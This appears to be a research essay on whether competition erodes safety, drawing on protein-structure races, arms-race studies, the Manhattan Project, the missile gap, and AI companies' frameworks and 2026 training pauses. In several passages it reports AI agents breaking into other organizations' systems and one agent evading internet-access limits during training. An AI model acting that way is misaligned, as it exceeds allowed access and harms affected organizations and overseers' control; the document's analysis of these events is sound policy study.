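The archive scores structures on common scales, so Hill and Stein could compare the quality of thousands of projects. They combined three scores into one index: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data held back from the fitting, and how many of its bond angles are physically implausible. None of these depends on how interesting the protein is. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the months spent growing crystals.

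Competition was harder to measure because laboratories keep their projects secret. Hill and Stein counted a race when a second team had already deposited its own structure of the same protein by the time the first team's came out. About 8 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories met this test. But scientists rush because they expect a rival, whether or not one exists, so Hill and Stein also estimated each protein's potential, meaning the citations a scientist could have expected before starting. They based this estimate on characteristics such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

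They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, using 16,215 structures that ordinary laboratories had solved for the first time. The high-potential proteins were almost 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race, compared with a base rate of about 6 percent. Teams finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a typical structure to about the bottom quarter.

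Among projects with the same lead researcher, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse in quality, so the gap probably doesn't arise only because careless scientists prefer fashionable proteins. The difference in speed, however, was no longer statistically significant. The possibility that important proteins are harder to solve also seems to explain little of the quality gap, since adjusting for size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced it by only about a tenth.

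### Scientists with less reason to race

The comparison group was structural-genomics consortia, which governments and other funders set up to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins and share the results. The consortia published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for ordinary laboratories, so being first mattered less to them.

Ordinary laboratories and the consortia did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins. On high-potential proteins, quality was lower by about 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories and 0.26 in the consortia. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. The consortia also took longer over high-potential proteins, while ordinary laboratories hurried. If the consortia felt some competitive pressure too, 0.4 underestimates the effect of competition. It could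 be an overestimate if ordinary laboratories chose high-potential proteins that were difficult in ways not reflected in their size.

Oddly, structures that had actually been in a race were hardly worse than the rest. Hill and Stein attribute this to their measure, which records whether a rival appeared, not whether the scientist expected one. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with proteins from other species. The human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and this extra competition was associated with work that was two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. But that estimate is right only if competition alone explains the difference in quality, which is hard to establish.

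In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly varied the chance that another team was working on something very similar. Those told the chance was above 90 percent expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told it was below 10 percent, and their score for planned quality checks was 3.4 percent lower. The project was imaginary, and only about a tenth of those invited replied. But the same experiment with 8,237 researchers from several sciences produced similar results, with lower planned quality in ten of eleven groups.

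Together, the archive and the survey are the best causal evidence that racing makes people do worse work. Racing saves a lot of time, but scientists report only a small loss of care, perhaps because few want to admit they would skip a check.

### Paying for the same work twice

Later teams eventually closed about three quarters of the gap between the quality of the original structures and the quality Hill and Stein would have expected without a race. On average, the best version of a structure appeared 4.1 years after the first. These improvements were expensive because a better structure usually needs new crystals, so the second team has to repeat most of the work.

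At $120,000 per structure, the 18,963 repeats that fully improved on the original have cost about $2.3 billion since 1971. Counting all 54,816 repeats raises the total to $6.6 billion, and varying the price gives a range of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. These figures include some structures that scientists would have redone even without racing. Hill and Stein offer them only as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they do not recommend less competition in science, because rivalry also encourages effort.

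AI developers can copy a software fix to every user, so they could repair ordinary faults more easily than a biologist, who has to grow another crystal. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once outsiders have copies of it, and a catastrophe might leave no chance of repair. An AI disaster could also destroy the developer that caused it, whereas scientists suffer little harm from producing a poor protein structure. The experiment with online volunteers gives little reason to assume that this personal risk would make developers careful.

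The prizes differ as well. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, a companion study by Hill and Stein (2023 draft), found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. If a modest penalty is enough to make scientists hurry, companies competing for a whole market might hurry more. On the other hand, private developers may lose customers or be held liable in court. This research is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect in AI than about its size.

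Structural biologists once had a custom for avoiding races. A team that had crystallized a protein would announce it, and other teams would usually leave that protein alone. According to Hill and Stein, the custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. AI developers would find it even harder to divide up the work, because they are all pursuing the same general abilities.

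### Arms races and disputes that turn into wars

Political scientists have spent decades testing whether arms races lead to war. They usually start from militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes end without a war.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, measured how quickly each side's military had been expanding before a dispute and multiplied the two rates to get an index meant to be high only if both sides were arming rapidly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the 71 that did not. Wallace concluded that arms races are at least an early warning of escalation and may play a central part in it.

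Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticized both the index and the way Wallace had coded the disputes. The index multiplies the two sides' rates, so a very rapid build-up on one side can make up for a slow one on the other, just as 20 times 5 equals 10 times 10. The bigger problem was that Wallace had divided the world wars into pairs of opposing states, so one war could count many times. Three states fighting four others, for example, would make twelve pairs. One of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when the world war was nearly over.

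When Diehl repeated the test on disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But only 13 of his disputes involved an arms race, and 3 of those became wars, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 50 percent. His result undermines Wallace's figures but doesn't show that arms races are harmless.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several combinations of the rival arms-race measures and dispute lists. Arms races were associated with escalation in all of them, and excluding the disputed pairs of states from the world wars changed the results little. The table includes one of her tests, which used Diehl's measure.

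| Study | Became wars, with an arms race | Became wars, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

By Sample's count, a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war when both sides are racing to arm, though roughly three quarters of such disputes do not lead to war. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, suggests that the risk rises because leaders who believe security depends on strength see a dispute differently, and make different choices, while both countries are arming. A concession that would have seemed sensible before the buildup may look like an invitation to further demands.

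### Whether the arms race causes the war

Bitter enemies have reasons both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. To see how hostility could create a spurious link, suppose that disputes between bitter enemies become wars 30 percent of the time and other disputes 6 percent of the time, whether or not there is an arms race. If bitter enemies account for 85 percent of the disputes with an arms race and 10 percent of those without, then about 26 percent of disputes with an arms race become wars, compared with 8 percent of those without. These rates match Sample's figures, even though arms races have no effect in this example.

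Studies of disputes also leave out any that an arms race prevented. Huntington (1987) asked when arms races precede war and when they substitute for it. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. Fear keeps most of the racing pairs from entering disputes, so they have only 20, of which 5 become wars. The other pairs have 80 disputes, of which 8 become wars. The racing pairs' disputes are more likely to become wars (25 percent against 10 percent), yet those pairs fight fewer wars. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, argue that this kind of selection kept earlier studies from distinguishing escalation from deterrence.

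People have also drawn opposite lessons from history. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, blamed the arms race for the First World War. But as History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts, the 1930s seemed to prove him wrong, because the democracies had failed to arm fast enough to match Germany, Italy and Japan. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a formal model of nuclear deterrence in which some arms races lead to peace and some disarming races lead to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) objects that their results depend on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack.

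The evidence that arms races are a warning sign of war is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause it. If the race itself makes disputes more dangerous, then at Sample's rates, settling ten disputes would prevent about 2.6 wars during an arms race and 0.8 at other times, provided no new disputes replace them. If hostility is the real cause, settling a dispute still removes one occasion for war, but the hostility may soon produce another, and ending the race would achieve little by itself.

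These rates don't apply to disputes between AI companies, which have no armies and can go to court. They apply better to confrontations between governments in which AI is one of the stakes. Even then, the comparison is imperfect because a battleship threatens mainly the enemy, while an AI system that nobody can control also threatens its owner. That shared danger gives rival governments a reason to compromise that naval powers did not have.

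An arms race in AI would also be harder to detect, because an index like Wallace's depends on visible military growth and much of AI's progress happens inside private companies. *The Algorithms of August*, a 2018 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, an American defence think tank, argues that AI is general-purpose software whose civilian and military uses overlap. It therefore predicts many separate races rather than one between the United States and China.

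### The atomic bomb after Germany fell behind

The United States started its atomic bomb project largely because scientists, some of them refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had a uranium programme. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the programme shrank to modest research on reactors. That same year, the American effort grew into the Manhattan Project. For about two years, the Americans kept racing at full speed because they could not be sure that Germany had largely dropped out.

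In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German weapon, left that December, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that they never tried harder to speed up the work than after the German surrender.

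By 1945 the Manhattan Project had purposes other than building a bomb before Germany did. The war with Japan continued, and President Truman wanted a result before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. The mistaken fear that Germany would build one first therefore explains the project's early urgency much better than its urgency in the final months. The project also had money, staff and ambitions that did not depend on Germany, and Germany's failure to build a bomb did not slow it down.

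The bomb also helped create a real race. Stalin greatly expanded the small Soviet programme after Hiroshima, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely based on an American design that spies had supplied.

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that haste reduces safety. Its physicists took the time to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the first two fatal chain-reaction accidents at Los Alamos happened after Japan announced its surrender.

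One government paid for the Manhattan Project and could have ended it with an order, whereas stopping American AI development would mean stopping several companies, each with its own investors. An AI model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. The Soviet Union had the American design but still spent years producing plutonium, while a copied AI model can run immediately on suitable chips. A government that raced against an absent rival could therefore build a system that a real rival then copies. If the system itself is dangerous, the unnecessary speed adds to the danger even if no rival ever appears.

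### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence soon projected that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears by boasting about missile production, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

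Satellite photographs showed that the United States, not the Soviet Union, was ahead in intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for them. But Kennedy had already enlarged the American missile programmes, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

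Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles made the American expansion easier to justify, but it was not the only cause. The air force and its supporters in Congress wanted more missiles anyway, and the administration kept building after it knew the belief was false. The expansion left the Soviet Union behind and gave it a reason to build more, though its leaders also had reasons of their own, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

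### How belief in a race creates one

The RAND game from earlier shows how a false belief can have this effect. When the shared cost of risk was 20, a country did better by holding back only if it thought its rival was more than 60 percent likely to do the same. Suppose both countries start with an estimate of 70 percent, so both hold back. A mistaken intelligence report then lowers one country's estimate to 50 percent, and it accelerates. The other country sees this and accelerates too. The first country may take this as proof that the report was right, even though its own acceleration caused the response.

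The survey of biologists shows the first step of this process in individuals. The scientists planned to finish six months sooner because they had read, in one sentence of a questionnaire, that they should expect a rival.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the dangers of describing AI development as a race, as well as those of an actual race. They warn that both could encourage cutting corners on safety and governance and raise the risk of conflict. They acknowledge that research groups were competing for scarce talent and that countries such as China had announced ambitions to lead, but they think researchers could help to describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that the narrative of an AI arms race misrepresents the risks and creates new ones, and that falling behind is not the real danger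 for any country.

This argument can also be misused to dismiss a race that is real. In the 1930s, governments that hoped to avoid an arms race gave an aggressor time to get ahead. The historical cases show that a false belief in a race can do harm, but they were chosen because the belief was false, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such beliefs are wrong.

A mistaken belief about a rival's progress in AI might last longer than the belief in the missile gap did. Satellites could photograph missile launchers, but a photograph of a data centre does not show how capable its models are. Released products and published research reveal something about rivals, though companies may keep their best systems private. Companies seeking investment or lighter regulation can also gain from the belief that a rival is close behind, as the American air force did when it wanted more missiles. There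 are doubts about whether China is racing towards superintelligence at all, so an American government that speeds up on that assumption could be repeating the mistake of the missile gap. Unlike surplus missiles, which could sit unused in their silos, a more capable AI system would probably be put to use.

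## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies say that competition limits how careful they can be. They have reasons to say this whether or not it is true, because it excuses moving fast and supports calls for rules that bind everyone. Better evidence comes from comparing what a company promises with what it does when keeping the promise would put it at a disadvantage.

### Safety frameworks with an exception for rivals

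AI companies make their main promises in safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. A company tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises not to release a model that has them until the matching safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) explains that the frameworks are voluntary.

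Some frameworks also let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to do so if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, which applies once a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As conditions, OpenAI promised to announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and Anthropic promised to press the US government to act.

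The reasoning is that once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second company adds little risk by releasing a similar one. This is fairly convincing for misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains less from another, but much weaker for loss of control. If two systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent, nearly double the risk from a single system.

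These clauses show that the companies expected competition to make their promises harder to keep. But a company can have such a clause for years without using it.

### The promises Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define level 4 before its models reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. By then its policy set out the capabilities that would put a model at level 4, but not the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had originally promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

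A revision like this need not mean that a company has given in to its rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, expected many revisions. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared the frameworks to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds problems. He thought critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revised the frameworks and whether they resolved the open questions. By that standard, a revision should be judged mainly by the reason for it.

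In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy and gave competition as a reason. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge and focused instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to keep commitments that bound only Anthropic while competitors rushed ahead.

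Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is the clearest documentary evidence that competition weakens caution, because the company named its rivals as the reason. The condition that replaced the pledge also resembles the Armstrong model with public information, in which the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. But a company may prefer to blame its competitors rather than admit that the safeguards were harder to build than it had expected. A weaker promise also does not always lead to weaker conduct. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next big training run.

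### Shorter tests before release

The evidence on testing time comes from journalists and mainly concerns OpenAI. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests to about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that staff and outside testers had days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

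Both explanations could be true. An automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less testing. But some dangers take time to find even with better tools. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The reports show that testing became much shorter at one company as competition grew, and that people who took part saw a connection, but not how many dangers the shorter tests missed.

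The share of resources that goes to safety is easier to measure, though the companies publish little about it. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. This is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumed for the labs in his model, although his figure is a share of all of a lab's computing power, not just the part used for research. One week at one company doesn't show whether the share is rising or falling.

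### When companies have held back

Companies have also accepted delays to test for safety. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was completing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, he told the team to take the time it needed, a decision he called painful. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

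The delays in 2026 were longer. Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, from general release between February and June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical essay by a software developer, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Six days later, the company began to release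 GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

In late September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns and that the company wanted to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorized behaviour.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. The delay would last at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. Amodei promised to extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

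| When | Company | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to about a week | Warning from its safety team |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | Its own judgment of the danger |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks or more | A break-in by its agents |
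| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | Further misbehaviour by its agents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Concerns from researchers and internal tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

### Whether the pauses followed incidents

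OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its systems had misbehaved outside the company. News agencies describe the September pause as a response to such events but disagree about which ones. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents earlier in the summer.

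The delays of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra were preventive, since each company acted before general release on what it had learned about its model. Anthropic's November delay is harder to classify. Amodei said no incident had caused it. But in September he had cited the attack by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic had by then disclosed break-ins by its own models. The delay therefore came before any known failure of the delayed model, but after several failures of other models had changed Amodei's mind.

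*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a small disaster would slow the race only if governments stepped in. These events count against that prediction, because in 2026 two companies slowed some of their work before any government stepped in. But the pauses were short, and a developer that waits for an incident before slowing down protects people only against dangers that give a warning people can survive.

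### How much the delays cost

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI reports that researchers from METR, the testing organization, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

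Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the six-week pause, however, and these will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The article also reports that the company had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and related teams, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. These figures come from Anthropic, but they suggest that it used the delay for safety and security work.

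Both companies also kept selling new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two more models on 9 November. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public, that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a continuous series of releases.

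Only a delay in training or research slows the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic kept Mythos away from most hackers by holding back its release, but it could still use its models internally to help build the next ones. The longest delay in the table therefore did less to slow that growth than its length suggests.

Companies may hold back when they are comfortably ahead or have plenty of money, but there are too few cases to tell which mattered more. With Mythos, Anthropic believed it had a lead of several months and used up much of it by holding back. Before the November delay, Anthropic had done poorly against OpenAI in the third quarter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But it had just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, so it had enough money to wait.

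### What the companies and their employees ask for

The idea of an agreed limit on the speed of AI development predates the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year, with an international agency backing the agreement.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter. It said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow frontier AI development as a whole. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those means, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have a large say in how fast their companies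 move. Their signatures suggest that the pressure is strong enough that even they feel unable to slow down alone, though the letter could instead be giving them a respectable reason to carry on.

Amodei went further on 12 September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and there had been the attack by OpenAI's agents. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own six-week delay is about a ninth of a year.

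He proposed three steps. First, each company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too (Alberto Romero, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, 2026).

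On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, it covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Gan noted that it sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

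Amodei (2026) announced the November delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also calls for a law. He sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

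Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. For pacing, according to UA.News, Amodei considered a cap on the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, but he preferred a rule that would block any model above a set level of capability unless its safeguards had improved to match.

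OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), on the same day. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and it has begun to publish its own results. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The proposal specifies no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body.

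OpenAI also wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this difficulty, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model explains why a company that keeps racing might still want common rules.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics argue that the leading companies want rules because the rules would hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's second essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of commentary, quotes his argument that incumbents with many lawyers would write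 the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei did not say who would control the regulator.

Tech Trenches also argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford a 90-day wait and a resident evaluator, but a smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs with much less money. The essay contrasts Amodei's public proposals with a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under that bill, a judge could halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei later wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the part on state rules.

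Another version of the charge is that warnings about danger advertise the product. Tech Trenches points out that each of the year's warnings came close to a launch or a financing event, but concedes that this doesn't prove anyone planned it. These events were so frequent that an essay published on a random day would probably have looked well timed too. Between Amodei's two essays, Tech Trenches lists two product launches, the public filing of the prospectus and the first day of share trading. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fell within eleven days of at least one of these events.

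Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day the delay was announced, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because the stock was joining several share indexes and index funds had to buy it that day. Nobody outside the company can check the original start date. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that the company postponed something.

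Several people who know the industry reject the charge of insincerity. After years of reporting on companies, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders believed their own warnings. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the debate about AI is taking place before a public that already distrusts the industry. Some of Amodei's proposals would also hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to have AI automate AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A mandatory wait before each new model could work on the next one would slow that plan.

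Liron Shapira, a commentator quoted by Albergotti, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks that by building AI anyway, they make it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. Amodei answers with what he calls a race to the top, in which a responsible company attracts talented people and its competitors copy its practices to win them back. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that a leader in such a race also draws others into the race for superintelligence, which does more harm than good if the safety practices they copy are inadequate.

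The companies' motives matter less for the claim about racing than for judging the proposed laws. If their warnings are sincere, the companies are going faster than they think wise. Even if the warnings are a sales technique, the companies are still competing hard, though their accounts of competitive pressure are then much weaker evidence.

### Why nobody can see the same company without rivals

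The conduct of these companies can be explained in more than one way. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August. Without rivals, it might have stopped for six months or not at all, since a company with no competitors also has fewer people watching it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected the July break-in before OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. Google disclosed break-ins by its Gemini model only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

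Measuring the effect of competition would require observing a company with and without rivals while its models, money and staff stayed the same. Anthropic has always had rivals, because its founders left OpenAI to start it. OpenAI had fewer in 2019, when it released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. That was much longer than the testing times of 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI had no mass-market product in 2019, so it lost little by waiting. Because the models, revenue and competition all grew in the same years, comparing the two periods cannot separate their effects.

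Comparing Google with Anthropic cannot show what either would have done outside the race, because both were in it. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its own. Google may have been trying to catch up, or it may have had more confidence in its safeguards.

A better comparison would follow one company from release to release as the competition changes, much as Hill and Stein compared proteins. How close a rival is to launching often has nothing to do with how dangerous the company's own model is. If a company consistently tested for less time when a rival's launch was close, and users then found more faults, competition would be the likely cause. A researcher would need to know when each test began, how much time the testers had asked for and when the company's leaders expected the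 rival to launch.

Embedded evaluators could collect these records if they had the access that Amodei described. Mowshowitz reports that companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property. After METR's work at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches, so outside readers have to take much of the finding on trust.

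## Rivalry between states: war, sabotage and deterrence

Companies can take their disputes over AI to court, but no court can force states to keep a promise. A race between states could therefore end in war even if every AI system did exactly what its makers intended.

### Why a state may fight before it falls behind

War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that one reason states sometimes fail to reach one is the commitment problem. When power is about to shift, the rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it can still win.

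In a simple example, two states dispute a territory worth 100 a year for the next two years. A war costs each state 10, and the winner keeps the territory from then on. One state is declining, so it would have a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only a 20 percent chance next year.

If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole territory, worth 100. Next year a war would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to it, so the rising state will offer it only 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 10 = 110, so the declining state attacks now.

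The rising state expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from the war, so each state would be 10 better off with a peaceful split that gave the declining state 140 and the rising state 60. But the rising state would then have to hand over at least 40 next year, when the declining state would settle for 10. A smaller shift in power need not lead to war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell to 40 percent instead of 20, next year's offer would be 30, and waiting could be worth as much to it as fighting.

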